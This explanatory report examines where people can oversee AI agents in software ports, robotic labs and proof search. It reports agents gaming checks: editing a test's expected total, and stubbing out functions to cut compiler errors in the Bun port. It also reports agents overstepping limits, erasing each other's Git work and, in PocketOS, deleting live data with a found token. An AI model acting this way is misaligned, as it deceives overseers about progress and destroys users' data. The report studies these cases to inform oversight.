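Programmers added checks to their work because almost every program contains mistakes that its author can't find by reading it, whereas offices added approvals mainly to prevent fraud and costly mistakes. Long before agents existed, programmers had ways to expose mistakes early, review each other's changes and return to a version that worked. Coding agents work within the same routines, so people can usually correct them easily. The routines help less when agents write more code than anyone can read, and they do little to protect a system that customers are already using.

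### What software practice already supplies

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, a folder with a complete history. Version control software, usually Git, records each set of changes as a "commit", and anyone on the team can go back to an earlier one. To try something out, a programmer creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which asks the team to merge the branch into the main version and shows every added or deleted line. These habits, along with design documents, tests and staged releases, supply all five features that make steering possible:

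| Practice | What it gives a person who wants to steer | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | A plan in ordinary language before any code exists | Readable intermediate work |
| Tests | A specific failure soon after the mistake | Early error signals |
| Version control | Any earlier version of the files | Reversibility |
| Branches | Unfinished work that can wait without holding up anyone else | Pause tolerance |
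| Code review | A colleague whose job already included approving changes | Existing handoffs |
| Staged release | Reports of errors before most customers have the new version | Early error signals, reversibility |

A design document lets a person steer a coding agent before it writes code that might have to be thrown away. In *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026), a maintainer of Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring tool, explains that a person had to decide what to replace, how to replace it and where the boundaries were before the agents started writing code.

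A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result against a known correct answer. Every pull request from SkyWalking's agents had to pass tests that started the whole server with real storage. Because the tests caught mistakes quickly, the maintainer could try changes to complicated code in minutes instead of days.

Code review can be a real handoff for agents too. Microsoft tried GitHub's coding agent for ten months on the main repository of .NET, its platform for building software. The agent opened 878 pull requests and the maintainers merged 535, or 61%. The maintainers clearly weren't approving everything, though the other 39% isn't an error rate, since some of those requests may have been unfinished or no longer needed.

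In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. If it crashes for them, the team can withdraw it before it reaches everybody else.

### From a failing test to a redirected run

Suppose a programmer named Lena asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The shop doesn't discount shipping, so one of its tests checks that an $80 order with 10% off and $10 shipping costs $82.

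1. The agent writes the code on a branch and runs the tests. This one fails with a total of $81, because the code has discounted the shipping as well.
2. The agent opens the test and changes the expected total to $81.
3. Lena sees the changed line on her screen and presses Escape.
4. She types, "Put the test back. The discount doesn't apply to shipping."
5. The agent restores the test from the last commit, corrects the calculation and runs the tests again. They pass.

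The correction took about a minute. The test showed that the total was one dollar off, Git still had the original file, and no customer saw the wrong price because the work was on a branch. But Lena also had to look at what the agent changed. If she had only waited for the tests to pass, they would have passed at step 2 with the wrong total.

People can check how reliable the tests are by breaking the program on purpose. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that modernises old programs. The user approves a plan before the agent implements it. Afterwards, the agent runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. If the agent halved every discount and all the shop's tests still passed, Lena would know not to rely on those tests for prices.

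### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the source of the earlier figures on why people interrupt Claude Code, also measured how supervision changes with experience. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is only one product. It also drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies run agents. These calls covered many more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link them into runs, so it analysed each one separately. Claude classified the data in both cases because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it.

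The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that better models were only part of the reason and that users were also trusting the agent with more ambitious work.

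People who had used Claude Code more approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted more often. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, and among users with around 750, over 40% did. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

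That seems plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The auto-approval figures cover only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been different from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people finding the setting. Auto mode is now the default, so the same comparison would mean something different today.

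Many pauses had little to do with correcting the agent. Claude Code stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of its pauses, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. In 7% of interruptions, people had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that it can recognise some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic warns that it may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

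In the API data, people appear to supervise simple work more closely than complex work. They appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across all calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

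Claude sometimes classified a person as involved when no one was, but when it found no one involved, it was nearly always right. The percentages for human involvement are therefore upper limits, though some people may have reviewed the agent's work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Counting individual calls also gives more weight to long jobs with many small edits, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most edits are easy to undo. The 0.8% figure therefore can't be applied to agents in other fields. Even in this sample, it amounts to about 8,000 actions.

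The study can't show whether people supervise well, because it counts interruptions but not the mistakes people missed. Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It does say that software is unusually easy to oversee, since people can test, compare and review the results before release.

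Use has grown since. In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week directing the agent, half of a normal working week.

### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month and consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and that the port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model use. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had reasons to present the project favourably, but he also lists in detail what went wrong.

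Sumner inspected the instructions more thoroughly than the code. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate typical patterns from Zig to Rust, and they turned the results into a written guide for the agents. Agents then wrote a second document listing how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and he read over both. He tried the process on three files before letting the agents translate all 1,448.

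At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Someone reading ten lines a minute would need over two hours to read one minute of that output, and about 42 working weeks to read the million lines in the final change. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the workflow, the script that assigned work to the agents, instead of correcting the code by hand.

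Sumner first had to do this about two minutes into the full translation. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some of them ran Git commands that set aside or erased unsaved changes, including other agents' changes. Version control, which makes an agent's work easy to undo, also let the agents undo each other's work. Sumner had Claude ban those commands in the workflow and resume the job. He later split the agents among four copies of the repository.

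Sumner made another correction when about 16,000 compiler errors were left. He had asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and some did so by "stubbing out" the faulty functions, replacing their contents with placeholders. This lowers the error count without fixing anything, so the count alone would have looked like good progress. Sumner noticed the stubs and some suspiciously long comments explaining why workarounds were acceptable. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. A few hours later, the problem had stopped across all the agents.

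At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, doing much of the reading that colleagues would normally have done. They saw the changed lines but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that would have freed the same memory twice, although it had compiled cleanly.

Tests then replaced much of the remaining human checking. Bun's developers had written its tests in a different language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. On one Linux system, the test suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full round of automated testing, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner kept going until every test passed on all six platforms, without deleting or skipping any. Before merging, he made sure the tests were really running and tried some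 commands himself. He also read a lot of the code alongside the original.

The port still caused 19 known bugs in things that had worked before, all of which the team has fixed. One came from a line that both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Zig line ran in every build of Bun, but its Rust counterpart ran only in debug builds, so a feature for web developers sometimes broke in the released version. Even a careful reader could easily have missed the difference, because the two lines looked almost the same.

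Another regression would have been easy to spot for anyone who read the right line. An agent had set a size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment calling it a placeholder until a later phase. The placeholder stayed in the code, and large projects hit the lower limit.

A calculation with invented numbers helps explain why Sumner caught the stubs but not this. Suppose he read 50 of the 1,448 files at random. If 5% of all files contained stubs, he would have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% chance of seeing at least one. If a mistake was in just one file, his chance of seeing it would be 50/1,448, or about 3.5%. One person can therefore still catch mistakes that many agents make, but has to rely on tests and other reviewers for isolated ones.

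### Replacing one component at a time

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent gave people more places to intervene. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who directed most of the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). In about 14.5 weeks, agents turned the original TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how the team replaced one component per pull request, directly in the main version, and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. A bridge between the two languages let old and new components run together, so people were using the first Rust components while agents were still writing later ones. If a release had a problem, the team had only a few new components to check.

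Sumner decided against this approach because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. But translating everything at once delayed error signals, since nobody could run Bun's tests until the new program compiled and started. Sumner recalls that "absolutely none of it worked yet" after the first stage of writing and reviewing.

The work was done in components, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, stresses that no human read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, an average of about 6,250 lines each. Toub put about three weeks of his own time into the project, and reading all the code in three 40-hour weeks would have meant getting through more than 110 lines a minute. His teammates also reviewed the work, but as with Bun, automated tests had to cover what the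 reviewers couldn't.

The release was also gradual. In October, users still had to opt in to the fastest way of running the new version. Bun's port likewise went first to people who chose a test version, and Claude Code was using it by mid-June.

### When there is more code than anyone can read

People can steer in much more detail if they accept slower work. Willison (2026) quotes the developer who ported the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine with Claude Code and Codex. The developer used hundreds of small prompts to direct what to port, in what order and what the new code should look like. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. At the other extreme, Anthropic reports that Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs team, used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend.

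| Port | New code | Time | Lines per day | How people and gates controlled the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | 25,000 lines | 2 weeks | 1,800 | Hundreds of small prompts |
| Copilot's runtime | 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | 7,900 | One component per pull request |
| Krieger's Python program | 165,000 lines | A weekend | 82,500 | Eight gates between phases |
| Bun | 1,009,000 lines | 11 days | 91,800 | Shared guides and workflows |

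The programs differ in difficulty, and four successful projects can't show how often such ports fail. Still, in the projects that produced code fastest, people controlled it in the largest chunks. They probably had to, because agents can speed up writing much more than people can speed up their reading.

*I shipped Rust I can't write Rust* describes a port to Rust in which Danjou insisted on reading every change. The port proceeded in steps of a few hundred lines, each small enough to review in one sitting. The model could have generated the code in a few days, but the project took between three weeks and a month, mostly because Danjou had to read each change while still learning Rust. Even with this review, the old program was still the standard for correctness.

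At some companies, engineers can no longer realistically read every code change. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft team of nine engineers that had 1,211 pull requests in a day. That is about 135 per engineer, which leaves less than four minutes for each one if the engineer spends eight hours doing nothing but reviewing. Even if most of the changes were tiny, nobody could follow how they all fitted together.

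Teams increasingly use AI to review code too. Copilot had carried out 60 million reviews when GitHub published *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In an OpenAI demonstration, a "watchdog" agent checked that other agents were following the requirements. AI reviewers can find real mistakes, as they did in Bun. But when an agent does the review, a person no longer has a chance to intervene at the handoff unless the agent reports something to them. If the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model, they may also share blind spots. SkyWalking's maintainer had Google's Gemini review every pull request, partly to catch mistakes that tests of individual components would miss.

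Ports are also the easiest kind of large project to hand over to an agent. The old program defines the right behaviour, so the team can check the agent's work against it from the start and has little reason to change the goal. Engineer's Codex points out that completely new software is harder because nobody can fully specify the result in advance. Tests can confirm that a feature works, but they can't show whether customers need it. Even in ports, Engineer's Codex notes, agents still tend to miss hidden behaviour in the old system.

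New software can grow just as quickly. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, three engineers directed Codex as it built a product from an empty repository. Within five months, they had about a million lines of code and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. They had no older version to compare the product with, so they had to decide for themselves what counted as correct. In such a project, people can probably steer most usefully by trying out the product and changing the requirements, which they can do without reading the code.

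### Code is easier to undo than a running system

Reverting code doesn't undo the changes it has already made to a live database. Suppose an agent writes a change that rounds every price in a shop's database down to the nearest dollar. The team can go back to the old code in seconds, but the database will still contain the rounded prices. Restoring yesterday's copy of the database would correct the prices but lose today's orders.

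The PocketOS deletion shows that the usual software practices help little once an agent acts directly on a live system. The coding agent sent its command straight to the hosting provider instead of proposing a change on a branch, where tests could run and a colleague could object. Git could have restored committed code, but it had no record of the rental businesses' data.

The same agent can move from reversible to irreversible work in a single step. In Anthropic's API data, releasing bug fixes to live web applications had one of the highest average risk scores of any group of actions, at 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 10. It also scored 4.8 out of 10 for autonomy, so these agents made a fair number of decisions on their own.

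A team can let an agent edit code freely while withholding access to the live database, but it also has to remove any access it gave by accident. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found on the user's machine, so removing such tokens from any computer where an agent runs would do more to prevent a repeat than reviewing its code more closely.

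## Where can people intervene in AI-run laboratory science?

Laboratory science combines work that an agent can repeat as easily as a software test with work that nobody can undo. An agent can redo a statistical analysis a hundred times, but once a robot has mixed two liquids, no command will separate them. How well people can steer depends on which layer of the work the agent is doing:

- Computer work: reading papers, proposing hypotheses and analysing existing data.
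- Batch design: choosing the next set of experiments, such as which chemicals to mix and how much of each.
- Physical execution: dispensing, heating, moving and measuring samples with robots.

A self-driving laboratory runs physical experiments in batches, and its software uses the results of each batch to choose the next.

### Hypotheses and analysis on a computer

Google's Co-Scientist does only computer work, not laboratory experiments, so people still decide which hypotheses are worth testing. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can add preferences and constraints, such as requiring every hypothesis to be new. A supervising agent then coordinates other agents that generate and assess hypotheses. Scientists can redirect the work by commenting on these hypotheses and contributing their own.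 *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that researchers have tested some of the leukaemia drugs suggested by Co-Scientist in vitro, meaning outside a living body.

Kosmos, from the US company Edison Scientific, also analyses data. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos carries out up to ten analyses and literature searches, then uses the results to plan the next cycle. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Collaborating research groups estimated that Kosmos did about six months of their own work in 20 cycles.

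In the version that Mitchener and colleagues describe, scientists couldn't interact with Kosmos between cycles and could only judge its reports at the end. This was a limit of the software. The work itself allowed pauses, because no data would spoil if Kosmos waited an hour for a comment.

Judging the reports takes a lot of effort. Scientists who checked 102 statements from three reports found 79.4% of them accurate. A typical run produces three or four accounts of discoveries with 25 claims each, so about 15 to 20 claims would be wrong at that rate, and the reader wouldn't know which. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis but only 57.9% for those that interpreted and combined results. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A scientist might have corrected that kind of mistake with one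 sentence after the second cycle.

In one case, the researchers ran Kosmos for 35 cycles and had it write reports after cycles 8 and 35. They found the earlier report more coherent and based the final one on it, though they also used analyses from the later cycles. Research groups generally reported more valuable findings from longer runs, so stopping early isn't always better. A checkpoint at cycle 8 would have let someone keep the earlier storyline and use the remaining 27 cycles to develop it.

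### One cycle in a protein laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how they used this system to make protein more cheaply without using living cells. The reactions combine DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients with lysate, the working contents of broken-open bacteria. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much was made.

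The robots work with plastic plates of 384 tiny wells, each holding less than a drop. GPT-5 chose 78 recipes per plate, with four wells for each recipe. The incubation time below is Ginkgo's usual one, and the other times are rough assumptions for a single plate.

| Stage | Time | What a person can still change | What happens during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 hour | Every recipe | Nothing |
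| Dispensing | 1 hour | Wells the robots haven't filled yet | Liquid evaporates, and reactions begin once the lysate is in |
| Check for lysate and reference samples | 10 minutes | Whether to go on with the plate | Reactions continue at room temperature |
| Incubation at 30°C | 20 hours | Little except when it ends | Reactions slow down if the plate cools |
| Measurement | 30 minutes | How to take the reading | Reactions may continue |
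| Analysis | 1 hour | The interpretation and the next batch | Nothing |

Chemical reactions continue when a researcher stops the robots. If the researcher halts a plate for six hours just after the robots have added the lysate, the reactions run at the wrong temperature. The plate will still produce results, but comparing them with those from other plates would be misleading. A delay doesn't always ruin a sample, though. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates incubated for up to 30 hours, and from the fourth round on, the researchers gave GPT-5 the actual times so that it could take them into account.

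Between batches, by contrast, the robots have finished measuring the old plates, and the new ones have been planned but not made. People can then change anything about the next experiment without spoiling a sample, so the gap is a natural checkpoint.

### What people changed between rounds

The researchers made many changes during these gaps. After the first of six rounds, GPT-5 criticised in its notes how much results varied between wells with the same recipe. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and replaced others so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round, they changed the DNA, improved the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the best previous result.

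By the end, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous best of $698, and the reactions produced 27% more protein. Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That may be true of the daily laboratory work, but it understates how much people influenced the outcome. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after people had changed the tools, the DNA and the lysate together, so it's impossible to tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's own choices. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says more directly that improving the protocol and handling the ingredients required human oversight.

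Software checked the individual recipes and rejected designs that broke rules on volumes, available ingredients or control samples. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some would fail. Of 480 plates that passed, two had basic flaws that the researchers discovered only after running them. In one, GPT-5 had changed a fixed volume and overfilled the wells. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the recipes, and the wells produced no protein.

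A biochemist could have spotted the sugar-only recipes in the design file. But if reading each design took ten minutes, checking all 480 would take 80 hours and save only two plates. After the overfilling, the researchers instead added a software rule to catch the same mistake on every later plate.

They also tried an AI reviewer, a language model that played a senior scientist and scored the designs. It isn't clear that this reviewer helped, because the best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in rounds without scoring.

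### Redirecting a run in Toronto

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let people steer a run while it was under way. Chemists in Toronto had prepared 28 wells to compare six ways of making a dye. An agent chose which well to measure next, submitted it to an instrument that separates and identifies molecules, and interpreted the result. A researcher approved the campaign once, including its objective, measuring method, permitted wells and maximum number of measurements, and the agent then needed no approval for individual measurements.

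About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The researcher was updating the request rather than correcting a mistake, and the agent followed it. But the software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the database, and the most important human intervention of the run bypassed the approval process meant for it.

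The agent later worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Over the campaign, software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, for example when another session was using the instrument. The agent's ranking of the chemicals matched an independent analysis, and it noticed two wells where the sample had probably not transferred properly. It retried one without success. After the last measurement, the researcher asked for both wells to be tried again, but somebody was using the instrument directly, and neither well gave usable data.

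Liu and colleagues also replayed the stored measurements to Claude Opus 5 with different limits on how many wells it could measure. When it could measure only some of them, it typically found the best one at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it could measure all 28, it went through them in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st. This was only one run, but it suggests that raising the limit can also change how an agent searches. A researcher who wants the best recipe quickly should probably say so when allowing more measurements.

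### Why a bad batch can look normal

Early error signals are weak in protein experiments because a dim well might result from a poor recipe, a blocked nozzle or ordinary variation. A failing software test, by contrast, usually gives the same result each time.

Ginkgo's first-round results were weak evidence of which recipe was better. Protein output varied by more than 40% of the average among wells with the same recipe. With four wells per recipe, the uncertainty was about 40/√4 = 20% in each recipe's average and √2 × 20%, or about 28%, in the difference between two recipes. A recipe that really made 27% more protein than another, as much as the project's final improvement, could easily have looked worse. After the staff reduced the typical variation to 17%, the uncertainty in the difference fell to about 12%, and a 27% improvement would usually have stood out.

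Repeating a doubtful experiment uses new material. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable equipment, not staff, make up most of the cost of autonomous experiments. Mixing the ingredients is irreversible by Zhai and colleagues' definitions, although a laboratory with enough ingredients can replace a spoiled plate. It can't replace a patient's only tissue sample.

Mistakes can also spread from one batch to the next. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that one false observation can distort later decisions. If a robot fails to add an ingredient, the agent may conclude that the recipe doesn't work and avoid similar recipes for the rest of the project.

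### The A-Lab dispute

An early self-driving laboratory shows what can go wrong when software interprets measurements without an expert checking them partway. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally claimed that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

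Software inferred each sample's contents from its X-ray pattern. If the target compound made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise, it tried another recipe. A misread pattern could therefore end the search for a compound the laboratory hadn't made.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the results and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They argued that the software had misidentified most of the products. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different kinds of atoms randomly share the same positions, while the predicted compounds had each kind in its own position.

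Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. Their corrected paper also counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. So part of the dispute was about what the laboratory was trying to make, and a more accurate reading of the X-rays wouldn't have settled that part.

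Gerbrand Ceder, one of the senior researchers, agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, according to Chemistry World. But an expert who looked at the first few successes might have raised both problems within days. The team could then have clarified what counted as a success or added another kind of measurement while the laboratory was still running.

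### Interlocks for work that moves too fast

While an experiment is running, a person may have too little time to prevent an accident. In Anthropic's data on agents' tool calls, moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored higher for risk than releasing bug fixes, though lower for autonomy. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, points out that traditional laboratory safety relies on people being in the room. A trained chemist may recognise that a reaction is about to overheat and act before it does. If nobody is there, the equipment has to respond by itself.

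An interlock automatically blocks a dangerous action, just as a microwave oven won't run with its door open. *Safe-SDL* describes a more flexible version called a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach a boundary. Suppose a reactor must stay below 150°C. Its safety margin is h = 150 − T, where T is the current temperature, and the rule is:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

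The constant γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the reactor may heat by at most 0.1 × (150 − T) degrees a minute. That is 5 degrees a minute at 100°C, 1 degree at 140°C and none at 150°C. If the agent requests 3 degrees a minute at 140°C, the controller allows 1. The controller always chooses the safe command closest to the agent's request. This works only if the equipment can control the temperature. Changing the heater's settings won't help if the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

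*Safe-SDL* also treats each physical operation somewhat like a database transaction. The software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and checks the result against safety limits before letting the robots carry it out. If the sensor readings differ too much from the simulation, it aborts. The framework includes a rollback after a failure, but that can't unmix a solution. The safest way to abort also depends on the experiment. A hot reactor may need its heater off but its cooling and stirring on, so cutting all power could make matters worse.

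Another approach limits which commands the agent can give. With *PUDA* (2026), software for self-driving laboratories, an agent can combine approved commands into a protocol but can't rewrite the code that moves the hardware during an experiment. In Toronto, the agent likewise had no direct access to the instrument. Liu and colleagues gave people an emergency stop that blocks further submissions, but nobody used it during the campaign. They caution that their checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

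People can help fix some faults. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had people control a robot arm remotely with a joystick-like device and a camera. They moved a vial that the robot had stopped carrying halfway, replaced a missing holder and picked up a fallen vial. People tended to finish faster when separate buttons controlled the tilt of the gripper. The study was small, used staged faults and didn't test whether a real sample would survive the wait. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that such remote repairs are already part of laboratory work.

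### Levels of laboratory autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales for how independently a laboratory works, often modelled on those for self-driving cars. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) includes a useful one because it specifies what people do. At level 1, the system gives advice and a person carries out every action. At level 3, machines run the experiment, but a person authorises key steps or handles exceptions. At level 4, the system chooses and runs experiments within limits people set in advance. At level 5, it can also change its plans and recover from failures with little human help.

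The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. Wu and colleagues put the A-Lab at level 4 of 5. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) uses it as an example of level 5, while *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) puts self-driving laboratories in general at level 3. Knowing only that a laboratory is at "level 4" therefore doesn't tell a reader when people can step in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that autonomy should be reported separately from reliability and risk, since a system can run for days without help and still perform poorly.

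*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a number to go with the level:

R = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

The Toronto researcher had to approve the campaign and then separately allow the agent to act. If each of the campaign's 20 measurements counts as a consequential decision, R is 2/20, or 10%. R is more informative than a level, but it doesn't count voluntary interventions, such as the researcher's request to measure every well. It also doesn't show whether approval is required at the right points.

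*Safe-SDL* suggests giving laboratories more autonomy after a run of operations without an incident, typically hundreds, and withdrawing it automatically if an incident occurs. This works best for mistakes that somebody notices, because a laboratory could misread its X-rays and still have no recorded incidents.

### Should people stay in the loop?

The main argument for taking people out of the loop is speed. OpenAI calls iteration the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and its project with Ginkgo tested over 36,000 recipes in six months. If a laboratory could run a batch every 24 hours but needed approval for each one from a scientist who works only on weekdays, it would run five batches a week instead of seven, a loss of 29%. Software also applies the same rules to the 400th plate as to the first. Scientists may also be glad to hand over the work. Riddle (2026) writes in *Scientists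 are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* that the goal is for robots to take on scientists' most laborious tasks.

This argument is weaker when rounds are long. Ginkgo's last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so a day of human review would have lengthened each one by only 5%. Staff also used the time between rounds to solve problems that testing more recipes alone might not have fixed, such as ingredients that didn't dispense properly.

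Expensive shared equipment is another reason to keep people involved. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* treats full autonomy as an acceptable goal for laboratories that own their equipment, but as an unacceptable risk at national facilities, where many groups run very different experiments and a failure can be costly.

People can check results while the robots keep working. Over 17 days, the A-Lab reported 40 successes that its team later re-examined, an average of two or three a day. If a careful check took two hours, an expert would have needed about five hours a day, and the furnaces could have kept working on other targets during the checks.

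## Can people steer an AI that is searching for a proof?

At Ginkgo, every batch of experiments ended in a measurement, and people could change the next batch in response. An agent searching for a mathematical proof may work for weeks without producing a comparable result. It can wait indefinitely for a person, and a mistake doesn't ruin any samples. But its unfinished work is hard to read, early signs of error are weak, and the work is rarely handed to anyone else along the way, since a journal's referees normally see only a finished proof.

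### Why progress is hard to see

The proof of a major theorem usually rests on many smaller results, or lemmas. Suppose an agent has a plan that needs ten of them. It has a 99% chance of proving each of the nine routine ones, and a 20% chance of proving the tenth. At the start, the plan has a 0.99⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 18% chance of success. Once the agent has proved the nine routine lemmas, a progress bar would show 90%, but the chance of success has only risen to 20%. If the last lemma is false, the plan fails, though the other nine may be useful elsewhere.

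A person could tell the agent to try the hardest lemma first, so that if it fails, it has wasted work on one lemma instead of ten. But guessing which lemma is hardest takes an experienced mathematician, and sometimes the difficulty only appears once the work is underway.

Slow progress isn't a reliable sign that a project will fail either. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent most of a year using AI models to work on the equations of fluid flow, with only preliminary results. A manager might reasonably have cancelled the project in July 2026, but on 15 August they obtained two of the main results they were after.

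Even a complete draft can be hard to judge. In November 2026 the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, on a problem closely related to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. AI may therefore help people find mistakes in unfinished proofs faster, but finding a gap doesn't show whether to give up, because the draft may still be repairable.

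By the earlier test, a checkpoint is rarely worth having if the reviewer can barely follow the work. Almost everyone, including most mathematicians from other fields, can barely follow research mathematics.

### What mathematics offers in return

Mathematicians can wait because delay doesn't make a proof harder to find. Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859, for example, and it would have been no harder to prove a week later. Mathematicians can also abandon a failed argument with nothing to repair, losing only time and the money spent on computing.

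Publishing a proof is hard to undo. In September 2026, Tao (2026) warned that a primarily AI-generated solution to a famous problem about fluid flow could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A solution would have little direct practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can and can't do. Mathematicians mainly hoped to learn from solving the problem, and they may have less reason to look for an illuminating solution once someone has published an unreadable one.

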